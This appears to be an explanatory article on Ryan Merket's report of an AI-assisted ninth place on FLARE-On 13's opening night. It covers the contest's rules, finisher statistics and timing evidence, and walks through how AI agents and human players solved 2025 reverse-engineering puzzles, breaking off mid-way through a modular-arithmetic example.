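# Ryan Merket's AI-Assisted Top-Ten Placing on the Opening Night of FLARE-On 13

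## FLARE-On and the work of reverse engineering

FLARE-On is an annual online contest in reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. Google's FLARE team, a group of malware analysts, writes the puzzles and runs the contest, and several thousand people enter each year. The thirteenth edition opened at 8 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 25 September 2026 and ran for four weeks. Within hours of the opening, Ryan Merket of the news site RuntimeWire reported that his account was in the top ten and that an AI system had done most of the analysis. How much this placing means depends on what the puzzles require of players and how the contest ranks them.

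### What a reverse engineer does

Programmers write source code in a language such as C or Rust, using names that are meaningful to a human reader and comments that explain the odd parts. A compiler translates that text into machine instructions, the very small operations a processor carries out, and writes them to a file called a binary. The processor doesn't need the names and comments, so the compiler discards most of them. A line of source code that refuses a payment when the balance is below zero becomes an instruction to fetch a number, another to compare it with zero, and a jump to some other address. An ordinary program contains a great many of these instructions, and nothing marks the ones that matter.

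Reverse engineers work out a program's purpose from its instructions, and they spend much of their time reading. A disassembler lists the instructions in readable form, and a decompiler turns them into approximate source code. This code is often ugly because the decompiler has to make up variable names and guess data types, and it does badly on code written to confuse it. When reading isn't enough, the analyst can run the program under a debugger, which halts it at a chosen instruction and shows what is in memory at that point. Ghidra and IDA are two of the best-known packages for this work.

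Malware analysts need this skill because malware writers do not release their source code. Zhang (2026), in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, points out that much of the software most important to security, including malware, proprietary applications and firmware (the software built into devices), is available only as binaries, and that an analyst has to work out what such a program does before any further analysis is worth doing. A company that finds a strange file on its network wants to know what the file steals, where it sends the data and how to spot other copies, and it can learn this only from the binary.

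FLARE, short for FireEye Labs Advanced Reverse Engineering, grew out of this need. The security company FireEye formed the team in July 2014. Sikorski (2014) explained in *Announcing the FLARE Team and The FLARE On Challenge* that FireEye's consultants kept finding malware when they responded to break-ins, its monitoring service kept finding threats on clients' networks, and its products got better at detection when somebody had taken the malware apart. FireEye started the contest to mark the team's launch.

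### Flags, checkers and agents

Hacking contests of this sort are called capture the flag, or CTF. The flag is a secret text that proves a player has solved a challenge. Shellphish's *The 2026 iCTF Competition* (2026), a set of slides for a long-running university contest, lists three common types: Jeopardy, attack-defence and a mixture of the two. Jeopardy players solve separate, fixed puzzles, while attack-defence players break into one another's systems and guard their own. FLARE-On is a Jeopardy contest, though its challenges cover a single subject and come in a fixed order.

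Many reverse-engineering puzzles centre on a checker, the part of the program that tests whether an input is correct. For example, a program might ask for a password, move each letter three places forward in the alphabet and compare the result with the stored text "iodj". A player who finds the comparison in the decompiled code can recover the password without guessing, by moving each letter of "iodj" back three places to get "flag". Real puzzles use encryption or long chains of arithmetic instead of a simple shift, and once players understand the logic, they usually write a solver script, a small program that computes the flag or key.

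An AI agent, a language model that runs tools and programs in a loop and acts on their results, can now do some of this work. It can request a function from the decompiler, read the output, write a script, run it and try again if the script fails. Codex, which Merket used, is OpenAI's coding agent. By the autumn of 2026, software for connecting such agents to the analyst's usual tools was easy to find. InfoQ's *Reverse Engineer Anything Project Brings AI Agents to Binary Analysis* (2026) describes a free, open-source project that connects Codex and its rival Claude Code to Ghidra, IDA and a similar package called Hopper. The project had over 200,000 stars, or bookmarks, on the code-hosting site GitHub. The same month, the security firm Synacktiv pitted two agents against each other in *UFC 666*. Both could work inside Binary Ninja, a similar tool.

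### How the contest works

FireEye's team and its contest passed to Mandiant, now an affiliate of Google. According to Google Cloud's *FLARE*, the puzzles are inspired by frontline malware analysis, and some draw on it directly. In a podcast that Google Cloud published after the twelfth edition, the puzzle author Moritz Raabe said that the obfuscation (deliberate tangling of code) in his challenge came from a real malware sample he had analysed earlier that year. Another author had built a chat program for a fictional ransomware gang. Players' main request afterwards was for more puzzles about malware. The team confirmed that it was planning a thirteenth edition for 2026.

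The puzzles involve more than compiled programs. In *Announcing the 11th Annual Flare-On Challenge* (2024), Nick Harbour, a FLARE reverse engineer who writes many of the contest's announcements, listed what ten puzzles would cover. The list included Windows and Linux programs, JavaScript, the firmware that starts a computer, a language for describing circuits, blockchain code and YARA, a language in which analysts write patterns for recognising malware.

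Opening puzzles can be very easy. The ninth edition began with a copy of the word game Wordle, which Harbour admits in *Flare-On Challenge 9 Solution* was too hard to beat without cheating. The package held a web page and three other files for the browser to load, and the sensible move was to read them instead of playing. The tenth edition began with a two-digit combination lock, which has at most a hundred combinations.

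From there the puzzles get harder, and players must solve them in order. Under the 2024 rules, each solved puzzle gives the key to the next, so one hard puzzle can hold a player up for a week. By contrast, crackmes.one, which ran a week-long reverse-engineering contest in February 2026 and named FLARE-On as its inspiration, opened all its challenges at the start so that nobody would be blocked.

Hundreds of people solve every puzzle, so the scoreboard needs a tiebreaker. Neither Mandiant's 2024 rules nor Harbour's announcement of that edition gives one. FLARE-On runs on a commercial contest platform called CTFd. Hackclub FERI, another contest on that platform, uses the common convention that whoever reached the tied score first wins.

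FLARE-On's results fit that convention. A Tokyo security engineer who plays as SuperFashi placed sixth in 2025 by solving every challenge in about three days (SuperFashi, 2025, *Flare-On 12 Write-Up*). Fifth place in 2024 took about five days (SuperFashi, 2024, *Flare-On 11 Write-Up*). More than 200 others also solved every challenge in 2025, so the number of solves alone could not have determined sixth place. In April 2024, FLARE also named one "Current Champion" on the contest's website, although 219 people had finished the preceding edition.

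Rank therefore mostly reflects speed among players who have got equally far. On the first night, for most of the field, that means speed through the early, easier puzzles, and the order has plenty of time to change. *Sierra Flare* (2025) describes finishing the twelfth edition in 4 days, 21 hours and 33 minutes, with most of that time spent on the seventh and ninth of the nine challenges, and considers that year slightly easier than the previous one.

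Everyone eligible who finishes gets the same small prize regardless of rank, which Mandiant valued at $20 in 2024. The first finishers received a coin, and the 2025 prize was a canvas tote bag. Malware News' *Celebrating a Decade of Reverse Engineering Fun* also lists belt buckles, medals and a skeleton key. Finishers can have their name or handle entered in a hall of fame on the contest's website. The professional benefit may be more valuable. CTFd, in a case study of its customer, reports that FireEye started the contest to recruit reverse engineers, and employers in this field would recognise a place among the finishers.

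### How many enter and how many finish

The first edition drew 7,140 participants, of whom 226 completed all seven challenges (Wartell and Sikorski (2014), in *The FLARE On Challenge Solutions*). No later edition with a published count has had as many participants. The ninth had 5,345 registered users and a record 494 finishers (Harbour (2022), in *Flare-On 9 Challenge Solutions*). The twelfth had 4,139 registered users and 273 finishers of all nine challenges about a day before it closed in October 2025 (Harbour (2025), in *FLARE-On 12 Challenge Solutions*). The table below adds figures from Harbour (2021), in *Flare-On 8 Challenge Solutions*, and Harbour (2023), in *Flare-On 10 Challenge Solutions*. Its total for 2017 is calculated from CTFd's percentages.

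| Edition | Entrants | Solved at least one | Finished all | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (2014) | 7,140 | 883 | 226 | Wartell and Sikorski; CTFd |
| 4th (2017) | about 3,330 | 2,620 | 142 | CTFd |
| 8th (2021) | no figure | no figure | about 340 | Harbour |
| 9th (2022) | 5,345 | 4,288 | 494 | Harbour |
| 10th (2023) | 4,767 | 2,718 | 219 | Harbour |
| 12th (2025) | 4,139 | 2,412 | 273 | Harbour |

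The number of registered users is a poor measure of how many people compete. In 2023 more than 2,000 of them never got past the two-digit lock, which Harbour found curious. Many probably never tried, so comparing a player's rank with total registrations means counting people who never started. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of registered users who finished fell from 9.2 to 6.6 per cent, but the share among those who solved at least one puzzle barely changed, from about 11.5 to 11.3 per cent.

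Players drop out at different points in different years. In 2025 most dropped out during the first five challenges, and those who reached the sixth had a good chance of finishing. In 2023 most of the dropouts came at the third challenge, and few people gave up in the middle. Harbour called the 2023 finishing rate, 4.6 per cent of registered users, the lowest ever, though CTFd's figures for 2014 and 2017 are lower (3.2 and 4.3 per cent).

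The organisers also adjust the difficulty, so finisher counts are a weak guide to whether players, or their tools, are getting better. The fifth edition had only 114 finishers, and Harbour (2018) promised an easier contest the next year. The team set out to make the tenth edition its hardest yet. The contest's length has also changed, from six weeks in 2024 to four in 2025 and 2026.

### What the rules allow

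No official rules for the 2025 or 2026 editions have been found. The closest guide is Mandiant's *Annual Flare-On Challenge*, written for the eleventh edition in 2024, and the 2026 rules may differ.

Those rules don't mention AI. The contest is for individuals. Each person may register once, and teams cannot win prizes. The closest thing to a rule on outside help is a promise, which entrants make by taking part, that all their responses are their "original work". No clause specifically mentions hints or passing a key to a friend. Entrants may not redistribute the challenge files, put them on a network where other people could use them, or interfere with anyone else's ability to compete. Mandiant may disqualify anyone who breaks the rules.

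In the contest terms, the phrase "original work" looks more like protection against copyright claims than a standard for how to solve a puzzle. It appears in a list of legal assurances about residence and consent, next to a promise to obey the law. Much of the document is stock legal language, and one clause forbids participants in this reverse-engineering contest to reverse engineer the materials, except where a puzzle or the law allows it. A strict reader could still say that a flag found by an agent is not the participant's original work, since the participant did not do the analysis. But players have always relied on software that other people wrote, especially decompilers.

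A safety clause may be more awkward for somebody using an agent. Participants agree not to use the files on any system connected to the internet, because they can contain dangerous code. Mandiant recommends a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can wipe and restore. An agent such as Codex normally depends on a model that runs on its maker's servers, so the computer it works from has to be online. A careful player could keep the puzzle in an isolated virtual machine and pass only decompiled text to the agent. It is unclear whether that would satisfy the clause, although its stated purpose is to prevent harm to the player's machine and the wider internet, and text alone poses little danger to either.

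## Merket's report of the opening night

Ryan Merket, an entrepreneur in Austin, Texas, runs RuntimeWire, a news site about artificial intelligence. The site has no human writers. Roush (2026), in *When an AI news site breaks a story*, quotes Kate Knibbs of WIRED, who calls it "an AI newsroom" whose stories come from software agents and carry Merket's name. RuntimeWire had just beaten WIRED by more than three hours to a story from a conference in Las Vegas, although nobody from the site was there. Merket saw an OpenAI executive posting about the event, found the live stream and gave its transcript to his agents during the session. He told Knibbs that the story was out "about six minutes" later.

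The same agents may therefore have written most of Merket's FLARE-On article, even though it carries his name. The article is also a contestant's account of his own result, published on his own site.

Merket reported that on the evening of 25 September 2026 his account stood ninth on the FLARE-On scoreboard, with all nine numbered challenges solved. He said that he supplied the challenge files, ran the contest account and submitted the answers, while Codex inspected the files, wrote programs to analyse them and tested possible answers. He ran Codex within his newsroom's existing investigation workflow.

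On that description, the jobs left to Merket were mostly clerical, though clerical jobs can still slow a player down. In the 2025 contest, SuperFashi, the Tokyo engineer who came sixth, recovered the picture containing the seventh flag but then couldn't get the website to accept the text. After many attempts, it turned out that "FLARE-ON" had to be in capitals and ".com" in lower case.

### Reconstructing the timing

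Merket's article first appeared 2 hours and 35 minutes after the contest opened, and RuntimeWire updated it about six hours later. The article links to a post on X, and the post's number can also be used to date the evening.

X builds the time of posting into the number it gives each post. In binary, the number's last 22 digits identify the machine that issued it and distinguish posts made in the same millisecond. The digits before them count the milliseconds since a fixed moment in November 2010. Dividing the number by 2²² (4,194,304) and ignoring the remainder removes the last 22 digits and leaves the count. For Merket's post, number 2103671282999177585, the count is 501,554,318,189 milliseconds.

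Computers usually count time from the start of 1970, and X's fixed moment is 1,288,834,974,657 milliseconds later. Adding the two figures gives 1,790,389,292,846 milliseconds, or 02:21:33 UTC on 26 September 2026, to the nearest second. The contest had opened at midnight UTC, so Merket posted less than two and a half hours into it.

| Event | Eastern time | UTC, 26 September | Time since opening |
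|---|---|---|---|
| Contest opens | 8:00 p.m., 25 September | 00:00 | 0 |
| Merket posts on X | 10:21 p.m., 25 September | 02:21 | 2 h 21 min |
| Article first appears | 10:35 p.m., 25 September | 02:35 | 2 h 35 min |
| Article updated | about 4:35 a.m., 26 September | about 08:35 | about 8 h 35 min |

The number is good evidence because X assigns it automatically, but it dates only the post. If Merket had already solved the ninth challenge when he posted, he and Codex solved the whole set of nine in under 2 hours and 22 minutes, an average of less than 16 minutes each. But he may have added some of the details when the article was updated, so the ninth solve could have come as late as about 8 hours and 35 minutes after the opening, which would raise the average to about 57 minutes.

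The article appeared less than 15 minutes after the post, which doesn't favor either reading. That would be remarkably fast for a newspaper, but RuntimeWire took only six minutes for its conference story. It could also have published an early version with a few facts and expanded it overnight.

If Merket's report is accurate, the account had solved all nine numbered challenges within about nine hours, and perhaps within two and a half, either of which would be fast.

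### How good the evidence is

The public evidence for Merket's standing is a screenshot. Anyone can alter a screenshot, and the scoreboard keeps changing, so a later reader can't easily check what it showed at a given minute. There is no specific reason to think that Merket altered his, and inventing a top-ten placing would have been risky with thousands of people taking part in the contest.

Even a perfect record of the scoreboard would not confirm that Codex did most of the analysis. A scoreboard records that an account submitted a correct flag, but not who or what found it. That claim depends on Merket's word, because he published no timestamped work records. A log of the Codex sessions would show how long each challenge took, how often the agent went wrong and how often Merket redirected it. One well-timed hint from a person can save an agent hours, and a later description of who did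 what can easily leave it out.

Merket's report isn't unusually thin by the contest's standards, since players who publish write-ups of their solutions seldom include a log either. But they do include a lot of checkable detail. SuperFashi printed memory addresses, intermediate values and whole solver scripts for the 2025 puzzles, and Harbour announced that year that the challenge files were available on the contest's website. A sceptical reader can run the scripts on the files and check whether they produce the flags. That confirms the method, but it doesn't establish when the player found it or how much help the player had.

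Merket documented only Challenges 3 to 9. Leaving out the first two matters little for judging the agent, since the opening puzzles are normally the easiest. Frank Wu also skipped the first two in *Sierra Flare*, his account of the 2025 contest, joking that nobody had come to read about them.

One of the nine flags was in a README file, the plain-text note that programmers include with software to explain it. Reading such a file takes no decompiler and no understanding of machine instructions. The puzzle's author may have put the flag there on purpose, or someone may have left it there by mistake. Either way, the solve counts on the scoreboard, but it is poor evidence that Codex can reverse-engineer a compiled program.

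Good players have long looked for shortcuts, however. The fourth challenge of 2025 was a program that wrote a slightly altered copy of itself and ran the copy, several times over. Its calculations were hard to follow in the decompiler. SuperFashi guessed that each step could be undone by performing it a second time, renamed the file to restart the sequence from zero, and let it run. After 150 copies and one small repair, the program printed the flag. Wu did much the same. Neither player had to work out the whole calculation, and both received full credit. Finding a flag in a README is a much simpler shortcut, but it is sensible for an agent to check the easy places first.

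The headline of Merket's article describes the placing as a "finish", although the contest had almost four weeks left to run. A reader could take this to mean that Merket came ninth in FLARE-On 13, but he was reporting his standing on the first night.

The word is defensible if the nine numbered challenges were the whole contest and FLARE-On ranked tied players by who reached the score first, as is usual. His account would then have had nothing left to solve, and nobody who completed the set later could have overtaken him. His position could have changed only if the organisers removed an account, corrected the scores or added something else to solve. But it is still uncertain whether FLARE-On used that tiebreaker in 2026, and organisers can disqualify players long after the first night, so "was ninth on the opening night" is more accurate.

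### The eight accounts above him

If Merket's account had solved all nine challenges when it ranked ninth, the eight accounts above it had presumably solved them all sooner, since an account with fewer solves would have ranked below his. His report therefore implies that at least nine accounts completed the set within about nine hours of the opening.

It doesn't show how the other eight did it. They may have been specialists using their own agents, specialists working mostly by hand, or people who, like Merket, passed files to an agent and submitted its answers. If all eight relied heavily on AI, the order among them might depend on who had the better set-up or who was at a computer at eight o'clock. If some worked mainly by hand, people were still beating Codex, at least as Merket used it.

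By Merket's account, eight competitors of unknown make-up were faster, so his placing can't support a claim that AI beat the best human players. His account also suggests that many competitors finished on the first night, which is more surprising.

### How long the leaders took in 2025

The previous edition is the natural comparison because it also had nine challenges. SuperFashi took around three days to finish sixth, and Wu took about 117.5 hours to finish. Even if Merket's ninth solve came just before the article was updated, his account was about eight times as fast as SuperFashi and almost fourteen times as fast as Wu. If it came before the X post, his account was about 30 times as fast as SuperFashi and 50 times as fast as Wu.

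The change in the field may be more informative than these ratios. A sixth-place finish at three days suggests that only five players had finished sooner in 2025, whereas nine had finished within nine hours in 2026, if Merket is right.

These are elapsed times, so they include sleep, meals and possibly a day job. They also don't separate human work from AI work, because both 2025 players used AI.

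SuperFashi used AI partly to translate code. The second challenge stored its logic as Python bytecode, the compact form Python converts a program into before running it, and the usual decompilers didn't yet support that version. SuperFashi gave a listing of the instructions to an AI model, which returned readable code with a few mistakes and some helpful comments that weren't in the original. On the sixth challenge, Anthropic's model Claude produced a translation that ran exactly like the original program.

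That sixth challenge was the chat program for a fictional ransomware gang, and the player had to recover two encrypted messages from a saved conversation. SuperFashi found a flaw that seemed to reveal the secret number behind the encryption, but using it produced the wrong key. After a long search for the error, SuperFashi concluded that the saved conversation didn't match the program the organisers had handed out. SuperFashi, who admits to not being a cryptography player, then turned to AI for another approach.

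The method it offered is a standard piece of mathematics. The program made each new secret number from the last by multiplying it by a fixed number *a*, adding a fixed number *b*, and keeping the remainder after division by a third number *c*. If *x* is one secret number and *y* the next, then

*y* ≡ *ax* + *b* (mod *c*).

With three such pairs, *a* and *b* can be eliminated, which leaves

(*y*₁ − *y*₂)(*x*₂ − *x*₃) − (*y*₂ − *y*₃)(*x*₁ − *x*₂),

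and *c* must divide this quantity exactly. Different sets of three pairs give different quantities, all divisible by *c*, and their greatest common divisor revealed it. Ordinary algebra then gave *a* and *b*, and with them the encryption key.

Wu solved the same puzzle much more easily than the sixth-placed player, who had spent a great deal of time on it. According to *Sierra Flare*, he unpacked the program, used a website to turn it back into source code and gave the result to OpenAI's GPT, which recovered the messages with no further prompting. In the third challenge, Wu gave a damaged PDF file to GPT and received the flag, whereas SuperFashi had repaired the file by hand and read the flag from the brightness of its pixels.

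The later challenges needed more from the player. In the seventh, the organisers had hidden a piece of imitation malware under mixed Boolean-arithmetic, a kind of obfuscation that replaces a simple operation with a long and pointless-looking expression. Wu noticed that the obfuscating code kept reading and writing four variables that the encryption he cared about never seemed to use. He had the idea of removing everything derived from those variables, and asked GPT-5 to write a script to trace it. He then blanked out hundreds of thousands of instructions, which left the underlying logic clean. SuperFashi, who had previously researched this kind of obfuscation, found a related trick, replacing the values that the obfuscating code read with constants so that the decompiler would simplify the expressions automatically.

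The eighth challenge was an app that asked for a 25-digit passcode. Wu used a debugger to watch how the app checked the code. Each digit contributed an amount to a running total, which had to match a stored number. There are 10²⁵ possible codes, far too many to try. GPT proposed a search that abandons a partly filled code as soon as the remaining digits can't bring the total to the target. The search found the answer in about a second, without Wu having to untangle the obfuscated code. SuperFashi untangled it with a long patching script and asked AI to simplify one of the expressions.

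The last challenge of 2025 is the most useful one for comparison with an agent. It contained 10,000 small program libraries, each with its own test for a 32-byte key, and they had to run in the correct order. In *10,000 DLLs and Too Much Math*, the organisers' podcast on that edition from Google Cloud Security, Sam Kim said he chose the number to force players to automate their work. He thought solving the challenge also required deep knowledge of reverse engineering and of some fairly advanced mathematics.

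GPT-5 supplied much of that mathematics. Wu described the ordering problem to it in a few lines, and it "immediately" produced a method for recovering the order. It also worked out how to reverse the matrix calculation in the libraries' tests. Even so, this challenge and the seventh took most of Wu's nearly five days. He didn't consider the final puzzle especially complex, but every wrong decision or scripting bug added time.

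Wu spent much of his time pulling values out of files, running scripts and finding out why they had failed, all between his questions to the model. An agent such as Codex can do these things without a person copying error messages into a chat window. This makes a large fall in solving times between 2025 and 2026 believable, but it doesn't confirm that Merket's account achieved one.

The puzzles also changed, and these times don't show how much of the difference that explains. SuperFashi was about two days faster in 2025 than in 2024, but Wu thought the 2025 puzzles were a little easier. For 2026, Google Cloud Security mentions programs written in Rust as one of the new technical hurdles. Such changes could make a contest harder or easier for an agent. Easier puzzles alone seem unlikely to explain a drop from three days to nine hours across at least nine accounts, but ruling that out would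 require the 2026 puzzles and more players' times.

### The final results

FLARE-On 13 closed in late October 2026. Searches in early December found no final standings, finisher count, official solutions or write-ups by other players, though these may exist in places that search engines cover poorly. In 2025, by contrast, Harbour published a finisher count and the official solutions before the contest closed, and SuperFashi and Wu had their write-ups online by 25 October.

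The final standings would show whether Merket's account was still ninth when the contest ended, and whether the organisers had removed it or any of the eight above it. If far more players completed the set than the 273 who did in 2025, either the puzzles were easier or the players had better help. The official solutions would give some idea of which, and should also reveal whether the flag in the README was part of the design.

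## How an AI agent solves a reverse-engineering challenge

Merket published no log of what Codex did on the opening night, but other players and researchers have described this kind of work in detail. In *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*, Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues (2026) tested three agents on 24 reverse-engineering puzzles. They divided the agents' working loop into observing, comprehending and planning to identify the stage at which failed attempts went wrong.

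The agent follows roughly the same steps for most puzzles. It first identifies the type of file, because a Windows program and a Python script need different tools. It unpacks or decompiles the file and looks for the code that checks the input, often by searching for a message such as "wrong password" and finding the code that prints it. Then it narrows the problem to one question, such as which inputs the check accepts or where a decryption key comes from. Once it has the answer, it writes a solver script, runs it and tries the result on the original program. If the program rejects the result, the agent goes back to an earlier step.

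### A five-letter password

Take an imaginary program that asks for a password and replies "right" or "wrong". The agent lists the readable text in the file and finds the two replies, along with the meaningless string "6?754". The decompiler shows that the program prints "right" only if this function returns 1:

```
for (i = 0; i < 5; i++)
    if ((input[i] ^ 0x5A) != stored[i])
        return 0;
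return 1;
```

The symbol ^ means "exclusive or" (XOR), which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. The function XORs each input character's code with the key 5A and compares the result with a stored byte. Reverse engineers usually write bytes in base 16, where the letters A to F stand for 10 to 15. The five stored bytes are 36 3F 37 35 34, which are the character codes for "6?754".

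Anyone who has the key can calculate the password from the stored bytes, because XOR undoes itself. If *a* XOR *k* is *b*, then *b* XOR *k* is *a*. The first stored byte, 36, is 0011 0110 in binary, and the key is 0101 1010. XORing them gives 0110 1100, or 6C, which is the code for the letter "l". The other four bytes work the same way.

| Stored byte | After XOR with 5A | Character |
|---|---|---|
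| 36 | 6C | l |
| 3F | 65 | e |
| 37 | 6D | m |
| 35 | 6F | o |
| 34 | 6E | n |

A solver script for this takes one line of Python:

```
print(bytes(b ^ 0x5A for b in bytes.fromhex("363F373534")))
```

The agent then checks its answer by running the original program and entering "lemon". If it had misread the key as 5B, the script would have printed "mdlno", which could seem plausible because flags are often strange. The program would have rejected it in a fraction of a second.

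An agent can do all of this without help. Real puzzles are harder mainly because the checker is buried in much more code, the test has more steps, and some of the code is meant to mislead.

### Connecting an agent to a decompiler

A language model only produces text, so other software has to run the tools for it. In the simplest arrangement, the model writes a command, the agent software runs it on a command line, and the output is added to the text that the model reads next. Nishizaka and colleagues used this arrangement, running Claude Code and the command-line version of Codex in an isolated Linux environment with analysis tools installed.

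Ghidra and IDA are harder to use this way because their makers designed them for a person with a mouse. But Ghidra can also run from a script with no window open. RE//verse's *Agentic RE* describes a four-day training course in March 2027 that includes using this mode to list a program's functions and cross-references. A cross-reference records each place in a program that uses a given function or piece of data, so an agent can follow one from the words "wrong password" to the code that checks the password.

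The course makes these results available to the model through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of offering tools to a language model. An MCP server is a small program that provides these tools. Deep Learning 101, a Taiwanese meetup group, describes a server for IDA that can list functions and text, disassemble and decompile code, follow cross-references, change names and data types, and optionally control the debugger. In *ImaginaryCTF*, ondrysak used an IDA server to fetch decompiled functions automatically for a puzzle that simulated a processor over a network connection. The set-up can be simple. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) describes a Linux virtual machine with Ghidra, an MCP server for it, a browser that the agent could control and a large collection of Python packages.

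A decompiler gives functions names such as "sub_140081760". Once an agent has worked out what a function does, it can give it a sensible name that appears in every later listing. Renaming should help with one of the weaknesses that Nishizaka and colleagues found, that agents lose track of earlier evidence during long runs.

When Nishizaka and colleagues took away the decompiler, the outcome stayed the same on 20 of the 24 puzzles. One puzzle became unsolvable, but three became solvable. In one of those three, the decompiled code suggested that the program checked its input with a function that never ran, and several agents analysed that function and produced a wrong answer. Claude Code failed that puzzle with the decompiler and solved it in 11 minutes without it. Each agent had at most three attempts per puzzle, so luck may explain part of the difference. But a decompiler's output is partly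 guesswork, and a model that relies on it without checking can do worse than one that reads the raw instructions.

### Two easy puzzles from 2025

The work is easier to follow in the 2025 contest, FLARE-On 12, than in the 2026 contest because several players have published full solutions. Merket's report concerns the 2026 puzzles, so examples from 2025 show the kind of work involved, not what he or Codex did.

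Harbour wrote the opening puzzle, "Drill Baby Drill!", himself. It is a Python game supplied with its source code. The player moves along a row of columns and drills down to find a buried bear, but boulders usually stop the drill first.

The agent can skip the game and search the code for the function that generates the flag. That function takes one number, so the agent needs to find out how the program computes it. The number starts at 1, and the program multiplies it by the player's column number each time the player reaches a bear. The program puts a boulder at a random depth in every column except one, whose number equals the length of the level's name. If there were three levels with names of 5, 7 and 9 letters, the player would have to drill in columns 5, 7 and 9, and the flag function would need 5 × 7 × 9 = 315.

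SuperFashi wrote a four-line script that multiplies the lengths of the names and passes the product to the game's own flag function. VNPT's *Flareon 12 Writeup Part 1* (2025), from a Vietnamese security team, instead describes adding three lines to the game to show where the bear is, then playing it. An agent would have little reason to play, since controlling a game through screenshots is slow and the answer is already in the source code. It probably wouldn't need a person's help with this challenge.

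The second puzzle, "project_chimera", hides its checker. The player receives a short Python script containing a long block of seemingly random text. The script turns the text back into bytes, decompresses them, loads the result as compiled Python code and runs it. That code contains another block, which it unpacks and runs in much the same way.

To unpack it safely, SuperFashi replaced the instruction that runs the hidden code with one that prints a description of it. This code needs Python 3.12, because Python's compiled format changes between versions. An agent can usually fix a version mismatch by reading the error message and installing the right version. VNPT avoided the problem by saving the hidden code to a file and giving it to PyLingual, a Python decompiler, then did the same for the second layer.

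The innermost code reads the user's login name, XORs each byte with a key and compares the result with 20 stored bytes. This is the same as the "lemon" checker, except that the key starts at 42 (2A in base 16) and goes up by one with each character. The stored bytes begin 6D, 1B, 40, 49. XORing them with 2A, 2B, 2C and 2D gives 47, 30, 6C and 64, the codes for "G0ld". The full name is "G0ld3n_Tr4nsmut4t10n".

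The program uses the name as the key to decrypt another block of bytes, which contains the flag. An agent that stopped at the first readable text would therefore submit the name instead of the flag. SuperFashi decrypted the block separately, while VNPT put the name into the program and had the program decrypt it. Both got the same flag.

An agent can automate every step of this puzzle too, but a person should decide in advance where it may run unknown code. Project Chimera was harmless, but an agent that habitually runs files to see what happens will eventually run a harmful one.

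### A password with 90,781 states

Solving the fifth puzzle, "ntfsm", requires a program that searches for the answer. The puzzle takes a 16-character password and checks it one character at a time. After each character, it saves its progress in hidden data attached to its own file and starts a new copy of itself to check the next one.

The saved progress includes a number that players call the state. Each of the 90,781 states has its own small piece of code that tests the current character. In the first state, "J" leads to state 2, "U" leads to state 3 and "i" leads to state 1, while any other character fails. A correct password produces 16 successful moves in a row.

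IDA could not decompile the main function for SuperFashi because the function was too big, and IDA crashed for VNPT. SuperFashi switched to Ghidra and changed one instruction so that the challenge program always jumped to a single state, which made the code for that state readable. The code for the other states had nearly the same layout, so both players could write a script that went through every state and recorded where each character led.

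There are about 4 × 10³¹ possible passwords made of 16 ordinary keyboard characters, which is too many to try. But the script's record is a map that can be searched by visiting at most 90,781 states. SuperFashi's search started at the first state, followed every permitted character and stopped at a depth of 16 moves. It found "iqg0nSeCHnOMPm2Q", which the program accepted.

Agents are good at writing scripts like these, and a person would find it miserable to copy out 90,781 pieces of code. The difficulty comes earlier, when the decompiler hangs or fails. Nishizaka and colleagues found that agents often persist with a plan after repeated failures. An agent could lose hours restarting IDA when a person watching might only need to suggest trying Ghidra instead.

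SuperFashi's script also contained many assertions, lines that stop the program if something isn't as expected. SuperFashi calls this good practice but admits that it slows down solving. It is probably worth the time for an agent, because a script that misreads a few hundred states without stopping will produce a wrong map, with no indication to the agent or its user of where the error is.

### Ten thousand libraries

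The last puzzle, "10000", has a simple main program. The player must supply a 340,000-byte licence file made up of 10,000 entries of 34 bytes each. In each entry, two bytes select one of the 10,000 Windows libraries (DLLs) packed inside the challenge, and the other 32 are the input for that library's checker. Once all 10,000 checkers accept their inputs, the program uses a digest of the licence file as the key to decrypt the flag.

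sudhackar, another player who published a solution, found the main program easy to follow and considered the puzzle more a test of problem solving than of reverse engineering. washi1337, in *9*, a write-up named after the challenge's number, reports spending about a day and a half on it.

The 10,000 libraries in "10000" share a common structure and differ mainly in their constants. There are too many for a person to read, and having a model understand one and write a script to handle the rest is far more efficient than having it read them one at a time. The CTF player Harrison Green tried something close to the one-at-a-time approach on an earlier puzzle, which also consisted of thousands of small problems. An agent using OpenAI's o3-mini model was good enough for the first version of that puzzle but too slow for the second.

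#### Finding the order

The libraries have to run in a particular order, which the program checks using a counter for each library. Many libraries use functions from others, so loading one also loads everything it depends on. In round *i*, counting from zero, the program adds *i* to the counter of every library it has loaded. After the last round, the counters must match a stored table.

Suppose there were only three libraries, where A depends on B and B depends on C. Loading A brings in all three, loading B brings in B and C, and loading C brings in only itself. If the final counters are 2 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C, the order follows:

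- Only A's own round adds to A's counter, so A ran in round 2.
- B's counter is the sum of A's round and B's. It is 2, so B ran in round 0.
- C's counter is the sum of all three rounds. It is 3, so C ran in round 1.

The order is B, C, A. In general, if *I*(*Y*) is the round in which library *Y* runs, the final counter of library *X* is

*S*(*X*) = sum of *I*(*Y*) over every *Y* that loads *X*.

SuperFashi applied the method from the small example to the full set. A script finds a library that no other library depends on, reads its round from its counter, subtracts that number from the counters of the libraries it loads, removes it and repeats. This always works because the dependencies never form a circle. washi1337 treated the counters as 10,000 linear equations with 10,000 unknowns and had a mathematics package solve them in a few minutes. In *Sierra Flare*, GPT-5 gave Wu a third version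 of the method after he restated the problem without mentioning libraries or licences.

That restatement was a large part of the work, and in this case a person did it. Wu saw that the messy recursive loading was really a puzzle about a set of sums. An agent with access to the decompiled code might have seen this too.

#### Undoing the matrix power

Each library's checker first puts the 32 input bytes through about 100 scrambling steps. There are three kinds: replacing each byte according to a table, shuffling the bytes, and raising the whole input, treated as one large number, to a fixed power. It then combines the result with stored constants to make a 4 × 4 matrix, *A*, a square grid of sixteen numbers. Finally it raises the matrix to a power *e*, keeping only remainders after division by a prime number *p*, and compares the outcome with a stored matrix, *B*:

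*A*ᵉ ≡ *B* (mod *p*).

The file contains *e*, *p* and *B*, and the solver needs *A*. The method is easier to see with single numbers. Suppose *x*³ leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 11. Any whole number that isn't a multiple of 11 leaves a remainder of 1 when raised to the tenth power. Since 3 × 7 = 21, which is one more than 2 × 10, raising *x*³ to the seventh power gives

*x*²¹ = (*x*¹⁰)² × *x* ≡ *x* (mod 11).

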